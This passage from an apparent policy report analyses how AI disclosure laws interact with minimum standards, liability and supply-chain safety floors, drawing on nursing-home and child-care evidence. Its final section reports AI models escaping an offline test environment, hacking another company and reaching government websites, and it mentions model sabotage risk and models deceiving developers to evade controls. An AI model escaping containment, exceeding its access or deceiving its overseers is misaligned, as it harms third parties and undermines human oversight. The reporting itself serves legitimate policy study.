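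This depends on quality being a fixed cost, like research. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) reviews later models with different assumptions, in which a standard lowers the profits of high-quality firms and may drive them out of the market first. So theory alone can't predict how the best firms will respond.

### What liability adds

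Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) explains why a government might want both minimum standards and liability. A regulator knows less than a firm does about the firm's own risks, so a single standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability adjusts to each firm's risk, but it fails if victims don't sue or the firm can't pay.

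Suppose care of x costs a firm x²/2 and leaves an expected harm of h(1 − x). The best level of care is then x = h. A small firm has h = 0.4 and no assets, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't affect it. A large firm has h = 0.8 and would pay for all the harm it caused. The regulator can't tell the two apart. The last column shows how much worse the average outcome is than if each firm took its best level of care.

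| | Small firm's care | Large firm's care | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Best standard without liability (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The combination works best, and with a lower standard, because liability already deters the more dangerous firm. This might not hold for AI, since a developer just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold might be unable to pay for a catastrophe that did more than $1 billion in damage. If liability deters the most dangerous firms least, regulators have to rely more on the standard.

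Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, ask when liability and regulation are complements. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and it can't be sure in advance how much care the court will require. A firm that is only slightly unsure takes a little extra care to be safe, but a firm that has almost no idea takes too little, because extra care hardly changes its chance of losing. In the second case, a minimum standard complements liability by ruling out the lowest levels of care. It adds nothing for firms that are already more careful than they need to be.

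Reporting could strengthen liability by helping victims find out who harmed them, and a court might use a published safety framework as evidence of what the developer itself considered adequate. But a developer that expects its own documents to be used against it in court has a reason to promise less. It also has a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents, as companies do in the models of data-breach reporting.

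### Two tools with the same gap

The multitask model can show what happens when a government adds a second tool to a disclosure mandate. As before, the two kinds of safety work are substitutes with k = 0.5, and each initially brings the developer a gain of 1. The model's second equation gives unreported effort as e₂ = b₂ − k·e₁, so raising reported effort lowers unreported effort.

| Tools | Reported effort | Unreported effort |
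|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reporting, which raises b₁ to 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Minimum of 1.33 on the reported work, without reporting | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Reporting, with a minimum of 0.6 on the unreported work | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Reporting, with liability that raises b₂ to 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows are identical. A standard on one kind of safety work causes the same substitution as a reward for reporting it, and a developer subject to both would have no more reason to protect its other safety work than under one alone. Crowding out shrinks only when the second policy covers safety work that the first leaves out.

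Reporting rules and minimum standards can easily overlap. The direct duties in Europe's AI Act, for example, cover much the same subjects as the Californian framework. Long-term alignment research could fall under the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks, but a developer could probably comply without doing any. Setting a minimum for that research would be difficult because a regulator would have to measure it, most likely by counting money or staff, as nursing home rules have done with staff for decades.

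### Minimum staffing in nursing homes

American nursing homes employ, in descending order of training, registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and nurse aides. The aides give most of the daily care and need only 75 hours of training. A 1987 federal law requires a licensed nurse on duty at all times and a registered nurse for eight hours a day, but otherwise requires only "sufficient" staff. By 2004, 40 states had their own rules on total nurse staffing, usually a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day.

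These minimums raise staffing. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) found that total nursing hours per resident rose by an average of 5% when California and Ohio tightened their rules. The trade publication McKnight's reports that the study used more than 45,000 yearly observations of homes from 1996 to 2006, including homes in comparison states.

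But the rules counted an hour from an aide the same as an hour from a registered nurse, and didn't count staff outside direct care. Homes responded by employing fewer professional nurses relative to aides and fewer indirect-care staff. Williams and Freund suggested a minimum number of safety staff for Anthropic. Such a minimum could fail in the same way if an AI company met it with junior hires and took the posts from teams the rule didn't count.

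*Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution* (Bowblis and Hyer, 2013) used inspection records from 1999 to 2004 and found that when states raised their nursing requirements, homes employed fewer people in housekeeping, food service and activities.

Some of that work, such as activities, is among the aspects of care for which homes received more citations in Lu's study of the report cards. A home under both rules therefore had two reasons to cut back on it. Neither study tests whether the two rules together did more harm than either alone.

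#### Homes that already had more than enough

New Mexico introduced its first minimum for total nursing hours in 2000, at 2.5 hours per resident per day, and Vermont introduced its first in 2001, at 3.0 hours. Bowblis and Ghattas followed 104 homes in the two states with a difference-in-differences design. Their comparison group was the 21 homes whose staffing had already been between the new minimum and 10% above it, and which therefore had little reason to change.

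| | Homes below the minimum (42) | Homes more than 10% above it (41) |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing hours per resident per day | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Licensed nurses' share of nursing staff | −4.3 percentage points | No significant change |
| Contract nurses' share of nursing staff | No significant change | −1.9 percentage points (10% level) |

The low-staffed homes gave each resident about 19 more minutes of nursing a day, and the high-staffed ones about 18 fewer. The average gain across all 104 homes, counted equally, was about 35 seconds. The cut at the high-staffed homes is the opposite of what Ronnen's model predicts for the better firms. Perhaps managers, and the courts, treat a legal minimum as enough.

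Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Bowblis and Ghattas sorted the homes by their staffing before the rules, and homes with unusually low or high staffing tend to move back towards the average anyway. Bowblis and Ghattas used up to two and a half years of earlier records for each home, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

#### Did residents get better care?

The evidence on residents' health is weaker than that on staffing. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe deficiencies and improvements in some conditions that need intensive nursing. *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) studied a 1999 California law that raised the staffing minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours. Nurse aides' hours rose by 10% on average, and by up to 30% at some homes, but patients' outcomes didn't improve.

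The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Matsudaira compared Californian homes that had to hire to meet the staffing rule with Californian homes that already met it, so an improvement across the whole state wouldn't have shown up. Chen and Grabowski also used homes in other states. Their comparison would detect a statewide improvement, but their estimate of the rule's effect might include the effects of other changes in California or Ohio.

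Bowblis and Ghattas found little effect on quality either. The only significant changes were at the high-staffed homes, where fewer residents developed contractures (shortened muscles and other soft tissue) or were physically restrained, even though nursing hours had fallen. This suggests that more nursing is not the main route to better care.

California raised its minimum again in 2018, to 3.5 hours, and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California's nursing homes with those in neighbouring states. Total nursing hours rose by 4.8% and aides' hours by 6.5%. Three of 13 quality measures improved, only one of them significantly at the 5% level. With 13 measures, chance alone would produce about one result significant at the 10% level.

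Compliance was also incomplete. In 2019, only about 70% of California nursing homes met the staffing minimum for aides, and about 90% met the overall staffing minimum. *The Impact Of State Nursing Home Staffing Standards On Nurse Staffing Levels* (Paek, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that homes added fewer staff than state rules required, possibly because inspectors focus on the quality of care and let homes decide how to staff it.

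#### Where the money came from

*State Nursing Home Minimum Staff Mandates* (2026), a study of nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023, found little sign of the closures that nursing home owners have long argued staffing minimums would cause. Its lead author, Rachel Werner, also led the earlier study of unreported care for short-stay patients. Homes under a mandate spent about $273,000 a year more on labour, but their net patient revenue rose by about $546,000, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health research institute that Werner directs.

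Werner can't fully explain the extra revenue. States may have raised their payments, or homes may have taken more Medicare patients, who are more profitable. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, points out that the study didn't examine whether homes cut housekeeping, catering or activities, or gave up beds for Medicaid residents. The association has an interest in the question, but Bowblis and Hyer had already found cuts to such services. The homes may have stayed solvent partly by cutting services that the rules didn't count.

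A government can also pay for staff instead of requiring them. Illinois changed its Medicaid payments to reward nursing homes with higher staffing, and *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) associates the change with modest improvements in some aspects of patients' health.

### The federal staffing rule of 2024

In May 2024, CMS issued the first national minimum for total nursing hours. It required nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. It also required a registered nurse to be on site around the clock. The separate minimum for registered nurses would have closed one gap in the state rules, because a home couldn't have met it by hiring only aides.

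The rule never took effect. Federal district courts in Texas and Iowa struck down its main requirements in 2025, and that July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) repealed them, effective February 2026. The agency argued that a single national minimum ignored differences in the supply of nurses and could force homes in rural and tribal communities to close.

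The 2024 rule also included a reporting requirement, which survived the repeal, according to the law firm Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. It called for public figures on the share of Medicaid payments spent on pay for direct-care workers and for support staff. The minimum covered nurses and the reports would have covered support staff too, so together they might have revealed the kind of substitution that Bowblis and Hyer found.

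On November 5, 2026, CMS proposed to drop these reports as well. The whole proposal covers 21 types of health care provider and supplier, and Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026) puts its savings at $320 million and 3.26 million hours of staff time. CMS says providers could use the freed resources to improve patients' health and safety. This is the argument that paperwork crowds out care, but the estimate doesn't show how providers would use the time saved. A LeadingAge official objected to the reports for another reason, saying that a narrow focus on direct-care pay could mislead policymakers because homes have other legitimate ways to spend on quality and safety.

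### Fewer child-care centres, and better ones

A minimum standard can also reduce the number of providers, as happened in American child care. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, used census records of individual centres from 1987, 1992 and 1997. States changed their rules at different times, so Hotz and Xiao could compare changes within states while controlling for lasting differences between them.

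When a state required one fewer infant per carer, the number of childcare centres in an average local market fell by about 10%. When it required one more year of education for a centre's director, the number fell by 3% to 4%. The losses were greatest in poorer areas. Hotz and Xiao also found that regulation improved quality, especially in richer areas. They measured quality mainly by the share of centres with national accreditation.

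An average for the remaining centres leaves out anyone the rule excluded, just as the death rates of heart surgeons who refused risky patients leave out those patients. The accreditation figures don't show whether a child whose centre closed went to a good relative or a bad unlicensed carer.

Cost is one reason for the closures. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care* links allowing one more infant per carer to costs that are 9% to 20% lower. The centre, which generally favours lighter regulation, concludes that changing child-to-carer ratios wouldn't significantly affect quality and that regulators should look at better measures of quality.

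Hotz and Xiao's results give less reason for concern about minimum standards for AI if those standards apply only to large developers. Standards that also covered small developers could drive some of them out of the market. The effect on public safety would then depend on whether their customers moved to a more careful developer or to one the law doesn't cover.

### Do reporting and standards reinforce each other?

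To find out, a researcher needs four groups of firms: one under neither rule, one under each rule alone, and one under both. Here are some invented safety scores:

| | No minimum standard | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 50 | 60 |
| Reporting | 58 | 75 |

Reporting adds 8 points without a standard and 15 points with one. The 7-point difference is the interaction. A positive interaction means the tools reinforce each other, and a negative one means their effects partly overlap.

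Hardly any research estimates this figure. The staffing studies measure the effect of a minimum at homes that also had inspections and, in the later years, report cards. Lu's study measures the effect of report cards at homes that already had to meet minimum standards. Hotz and Xiao study two kinds of standards but no reporting rule. Each fills in at most one row or column of the table.

The nursing home data could support a rough test. Ohio tightened its staffing rule during the period that Chen and Grabowski studied, and it was also a pilot state for the report cards. But the pilot was short, and one state with both changes is a weak basis for an estimate. Child care may offer more chances to test this, since many states now publish quality ratings for centres that must also meet licensing rules.

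This gap in the research limits how far the earlier evidence applies to AI. The mines and water suppliers that became safer after reporting rules were largely reporting violations of existing safety standards. Investors or customers could see at once that something was wrong because a regulator had already set those standards. Under the state AI laws, developers report against standards that they mostly write themselves, so the same publicity might achieve less. The fracking rules are a partial counterexample, because rivers became cleaner even though the rules set no new limits on pollution.

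## Models of AI regulation in which one firm's duty changes another's effort

The state AI laws apply to companies that train the largest models, but many people use those models through products that other companies built on them. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may combine a developer's general-purpose model with a medical software company's own training data and filters. Its safety depends on both companies, so a rule for one may change how much effort the other puts into safety. The single-firm model of reported and unreported effort does not include this effect.

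Several recent models include an effect of one firm's duty on another firm's effort, or examine related effects of testing, liability and certification. Nobody has estimated any of these models from data, so they can show when an effect could occur, but not how large it is or how often it happens.

### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces any safety floors (minimum levels of safety). The firms then agree on the share of revenue, δ, that the developer will receive, and the specialist gets the rest. The developer brings the model to a safety level of β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁, the level of the finished product. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

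In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, and each unit of final safety brings in revenue of r. The firms' profits are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety costs each firm. A floor on the developer is a minimum for β₀, and a floor on the specialist is a minimum for β₁, which includes the safety the developer has already built in.

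Without floors, the specialist keeps adding safety until one more unit costs as much as it earns. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁), whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit of its own work to raise final safety by one unit, and it invests δr/(2c₀). The product's safety is the sum of the two:

β₁ = δr/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁)

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a profit of 0.1875.

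### A weak floor on the specialist

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must raise the product from 0 to 0.4 by itself. That costs the specialist 0.16 and brings it 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

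So the developer cuts its investment by 0.25, the specialist raises its own by only 0.15, and the product becomes less safe. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. The table applies their formulas to several floors, with revenue always split equally.

| Floor on the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
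| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe than it was before. Floors below 0.375 don't, because the developer would earn too little from a barely compliant product to choose that option. A floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because any product that complies is at least as safe as before. With a floor of 0.6, the product becomes safer, but the developer contributes only enough to stop the specialist from quitting.

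Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. With the same costs, harmful floors run from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.3 to 0.5 if it gets 80%.

The floor is less likely to backfire if the firms can change the split in response. If they chose the split that maximised their combined profit, they would respond to a floor of 0.4 by cutting the developer's share to just under 40%. The developer would then gain nothing by reducing its safety work, and the product's safety would stay at 0.5. But renegotiation doesn't always prevent a fall in safety. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, with a floor of 0.49, the firms agree on a new split and safety still falls, though only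 to 0.49.

They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. The floor again backfired when it was slightly below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist. In related examples with a floor on the specialist alone, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the specialist.

### Floors on both firms

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but shares the revenue from it. Both would earn more if both did more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Safety floors for both firms solve this problem. If the developer must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, each firm adds 0.3 and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.21. With floors of 0.5 and 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as without regulation.

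Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game, some pair of slightly higher floors always raises both firms' profits, unless one firm takes all the revenue. They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

A floor on the developer alone also makes the product safer. If the developer must reach 0.3, the specialist still adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.55. The developer's profit falls slightly, to 0.185, and the specialist's rises to 0.2125.

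### From safety floors to reporting duties

The rule in this model sets a minimum level of safety and does not require disclosure. Laufer and colleagues stress in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law. The model also treats all safety as one kind, so it can show one firm doing less because another must do more, but not a firm neglecting unreported work in favour of reported work.

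The backfiring argument doesn't directly apply to disclosure. The developer can stop investing only because the law forces the specialist to make up most of the difference. If the specialist just had to report the product's safety, it would still add only 0.25. A developer that invested nothing would then leave the product's safety at 0.25 and cut its own profit to 0.125.

The link through revenue does carry over to disclosure. The model assumes that revenue already depends on the product's true safety, as if customers could see it. If they can't, accurate reports could make them respond more strongly to safety, which would raise r. If r rises from 1 to 1.5, each firm's contribution grows from 0.25 to 0.375 and the product's safety reaches 0.75. A duty on the specialist alone would then lead the developer to do more safety work too.

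Backfiring could return if customers used the reports to set a pass mark. Suppose hospitals refuse to buy any chatbot with a reported safety level below 0.4, but otherwise pay as before. The specialist then faces the same choice as under a legal floor of 0.4, and the developer can again stop investing. Hospitals that set a modest pass mark like this would get a less safe chatbot than if they had set none.

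In this model, a fixed reporting cost matters only if it is high enough to drive the specialist out of business. If the cost were 0.2, more than the specialist's whole profit, the developer would raise its own investment from 0.25 to 0.275 to keep the specialist operating.

In the simple model, regulation backfires when it places a floor on the specialist. The state AI laws place their duties on the developer, so the model gives little reason to fear that they will make products built on large models less safe. The model also suggests that California's requirement that developers comply with their own published frameworks will have a limited effect. A developer that promised 0.3 while the specialist promised nothing would lose money, so a profit-seeking developer would promise no more than the 0.25 it already planned.

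### Two models with different results

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also studies minimum safety levels in a supply chain but finds no case in which they backfire. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a single developer whose product may harm everyone, and finds that mandatory testing works best when combined with liability.

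| Model | Companies | Why the developer cares about safety | Rules | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | A developer and a specialist | It shares revenue that rises with safety | Minimum safety | A weak floor on the specialist alone can lower safety |
| Tsoy | A provider and several competing firms that use its model | Firms pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents | Minimum safety, fines, subsidies | A minimum does not lower safety investment |
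| Guerreiro and colleagues | One developer | It suffers a small part of the harm, and pays for the rest only if liable | Approval, testing, liability | Testing and capped liability together come close to the best outcome |

#### When safer models earn higher fees

Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the model provider's. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for access to it.

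Both sides invest by collecting data for safety training. If the provider's investment is n, it is worth n^ρ to each agency, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful than an agency's own. An agency that wants a total of k_m adds whatever is missing:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose each agency wants total safety of 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider invests 36, that is worth 6 to each agency, and each adds 4. If the provider invests 64, that is worth 8, and each agency adds only 2, half as much as before, while its chatbot stays equally safe.

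If a disclosure law led developers to do more safety work, specialists could also cut their safety budgets sharply without making their products less safe. To judge the law, a researcher would therefore have to measure the safety of the finished products as well as the specialists' spending.

Tsoy attributes the lack of backfiring to differences in how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The most important difference is probably when the firms agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, firms fix their shares before the developer invests, and the specialist's safety costs don't reduce what the developer receives. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate the access fee after the provider has invested, and they pay less if they have a lot of safety work left to do.

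Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, the developer and the specialist split what is left after the specialist's safety costs, instead of splitting the revenue. Without a floor, the developer would add 0.25 and the specialist 0.5, and the developer would earn 0.1875. Under a floor of 0.7, the developer would have no reason to cut back, because it would bear half of the specialist's extra costs and would earn only 0.105 if it added nothing.

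In Tsoy's model, the provider can still invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit to the agencies. Very strict minimums could also slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement and similar downstream firms. It covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not the catastrophic risks that the state AI laws mainly address.

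#### Testing combined with liability

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their possible harm is more uncertain. The harm falls on every household, including those that don't buy the product. Testing the algorithm on a few users reveals exactly how harmful it is but delays its full release.

The developer bears only as much of the harm as one household does. With 99 households, it would be willing to release an algorithm up to 100 times as harmful as the most harmful one that society should accept. Requiring a regulator's approval before wide release doesn't fully solve this, because the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel.

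Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem by itself, but a company can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore also consider liability capped at the developer's revenue. Suppose an algorithm would earn 100 and has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 worth of harm to others. The expected harm is 200, more than the algorithm would earn, so releasing it untested is a bad idea. But the developer would pay at most 100, and on average only 10, so it releases the algorithm anyway.

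If the law requires a test first, the developer learns whether the algorithm is harmful. Selling a harmful algorithm would bring in 100 and cost 100 in liability, and the developer would also suffer its share of the harm, so it withdraws the algorithm. Combining required testing with liability gives the best possible outcome whenever testing is worth the delay.

In this model, testing without liability is not enough, and publishing the test results would hardly help. A household's own purchase has almost no effect on the harm it suffers, so bad results would not deter it from buying. The same may be true of catastrophic AI risks, whose victims need not be the developer's customers. A duty to report might still help by making liability easier to enforce.

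The assumption that a small test reveals all the harm is optimistic, particularly for rare catastrophes. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, instead combines liability with a period during which attackers don't yet have access to a model. A longer period justifies liability at least as high as a shorter one does, but if delaying wider access causes losses, a shorter period with partial liability can be better.

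### Certification that only some users understand

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model AI certification and disclosure. Two competing companies each choose whether to offer a basic AI model or one that is more reliable but slower and more expensive. A company with the reliable model can pay for truthful certification, such as an audited evaluation. Only some users understand the certification. The others judge by price and speed, although they too would benefit from fewer errors.

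In the following example, the extra reliability is worth 2 to each user, the slower speed costs each user 0.2, and serving each user costs the company 0.3 more. Developing the reliable model also has a fixed cost of 0.35. (In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the remaining constants are t = 1, k = 1 and ρ = 0.5.)

| Users who understand reliability before any certification | Highest fixed cost at which one company would develop the reliable model | Outcome at a fixed cost of 0.35 |
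|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 | Neither develops it |
| 40% | 0.18 | Neither develops it |
| 60% | 0.36 | One develops it |

Even in the 20% case, society would gain from one reliable model at any fixed cost up to about 0.76, but too few customers would reward the company that built it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

Better reports can help by raising the share of users who understand them, while liability can help even without that improvement. In the 20% case, one company would develop the reliable model if doing so saved it 0.8 per user in expected liability. A minimum standard would force both companies to offer the reliable model, which is worthwhile in this example but could be wasteful for casual uses where errors matter little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a disclosure mandate to replace liability or minimum standards if few users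 can interpret the information.

Their model gives a reason to make safety reports easier to understand, but it can't show whether mandatory disclosure crowds out other safety work. Certification is voluntary in the model. Reliability is also the only kind of quality that a company can improve, so no company can neglect something that the certificate leaves out.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models self-interested AI creators and users who may learn about the creators from the media. In the model, media coverage can lead creators to make safe products, but not if the information is too unreliable or safety costs too much. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) tests disclosure rules in an experimental market for AI systems, but it examines users' choices, not developers' spending on safety.

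*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the multitask problem. It simulates six AI companies that repeatedly divide their budgets among research, safety and product development, while simulated customers, investors, journalists and a regulator respond. On average, the simulated benchmarks overweight reasoning and coding relative to users' needs, and late in a run they underweight safety. A company that follows its benchmark scores therefore neglects some of what its users need.

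Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study what happens when evaluators keep a benchmark's questions and scoring weights secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Researchers could use the same set-up to explore whether a disclosure mandate shifts safety budgets. However, Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's values by hand and present its results as hypotheses to test, not predictions.

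## What is known about frontier AI developers

Anthropic was publishing long safety documents before any law required them, so its record best shows how much work SB 53 has added. In October 2025, two months before the law took effect, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's own policy might later impose.

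By August 2026 Anthropic had expanded the pilot into its *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. Its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) runs from page 17 to past page 80. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that the 186-page report discloses much that Anthropic did not have to.

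Most of this growth probably comes from Anthropic's own policy of regular risk reports.

| | Before 2026 | In 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | A revised version, plus a separate Frontier Compliance Framework | Law, for the second document |
| Report with each new model | System card | System card | Little change |
| Company-wide risk report | Pilot on one kind of risk | Reports in February and August on several kinds | Company policy |
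| Summary of risk from internal use | No legal duty | Sent to the state, by default every three months | Law |
| Incident report | No legal duty | Sent to the state within 15 days of discovery | Law |

The quarterly summaries can draw on the risk reports, so the law has probably added little to the writing Anthropic already did. OpenAI was also already issuing a safety report with each major launch. The extra work is likely to be greater at companies that had published less.

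*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. IBM scored highest, xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, and the average was 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average in the 2024 edition was 58. The drop may overstate how much more secretive companies have become, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers compiled the information for six of the companies, including Anthropic and xAI, while the other seven submitted their own reports.

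The index came out in December 2025, so it provides a baseline for SB 53 but doesn't measure the law's effects. The 2024 edition shows that requests without legal force can lead developers to disclose more. When the researchers asked for information, developers disclosed new material on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

### Costs, staff and budgets

No large developer appears to have published what SB 53 costs it or its annual safety spending. The few published figures measure different things.

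The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. That estimate covers products such as hiring software and does not indicate the cost for a company that trains general-purpose models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's long reports and model cards among the safety measures that have been "very costly to us commercially", but gives no amount.

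The best-known figures on safety staff are from August 2024. Google DeepMind's main team for long-term AI safety wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had nearly doubled in that time but did not give its size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 people at OpenAI were still working on the safety of human-level AI, down from about 30.

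OpenAI made the clearest public promise about resources. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research had never received that much.

The figures can't be compared across companies or years, except that DeepMind's two growth rates can be compared with each other because they describe the same team. All of the figures predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law changed anything.

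Anthropic has filed a prospectus for a stock market listing. Listed companies in the United States have to publish their research and development costs, but accounting rules don't require them to show how much of that spending is on safety.

Some of the people who write about risk at Anthropic also do alignment research. Four people wrote the company's pilot report and two more reviewed it internally. The six included the alignment researchers Fabien Roger and Evan Hubinger, and Holden Karnofsky, who later warned that safety-minded staff risked being diverted from their priorities. But they wrote the pilot before the law took effect, and their names don't show how many hours each of them spent on it or what they would have done instead.

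### California's first year

California has not published a count of incident reports. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature its first yearly summary on January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any.

Each report can also be very brief. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This alerts officials to the incident but doesn't give them enough information to learn what went wrong.

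The most serious known incident of 2026 may not have required a report under SB 53. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An intrusion that injures nobody would therefore qualify only if it involved catastrophic-risk harm or that kind of deception.

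OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* adds that OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal security. Under these proposals, developers would have to monitor their models as well as report what they happen to notice.

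California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws. The announcement names two laws on children's chatbots and toys that the office is ready to enforce, but does not name SB 53.

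Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The claims rest on public nuisance and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article mentions no claim under SB 53, so Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under that law so far. The suit could still affect safety spending, because older laws let the state challenge conduct that the disclosure mandate does not regulate.

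OpenAI responded to the attack by promising more isolated test environments and "investing significantly more" in the ability to intervene when models misbehave, but it gave no amount. The incident would explain any new spending at least as well as a reporting law would, as with companies that suffer data breaches.

#### Incidents that turned up later

Both companies found more incidents when they investigated further. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the SEC and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

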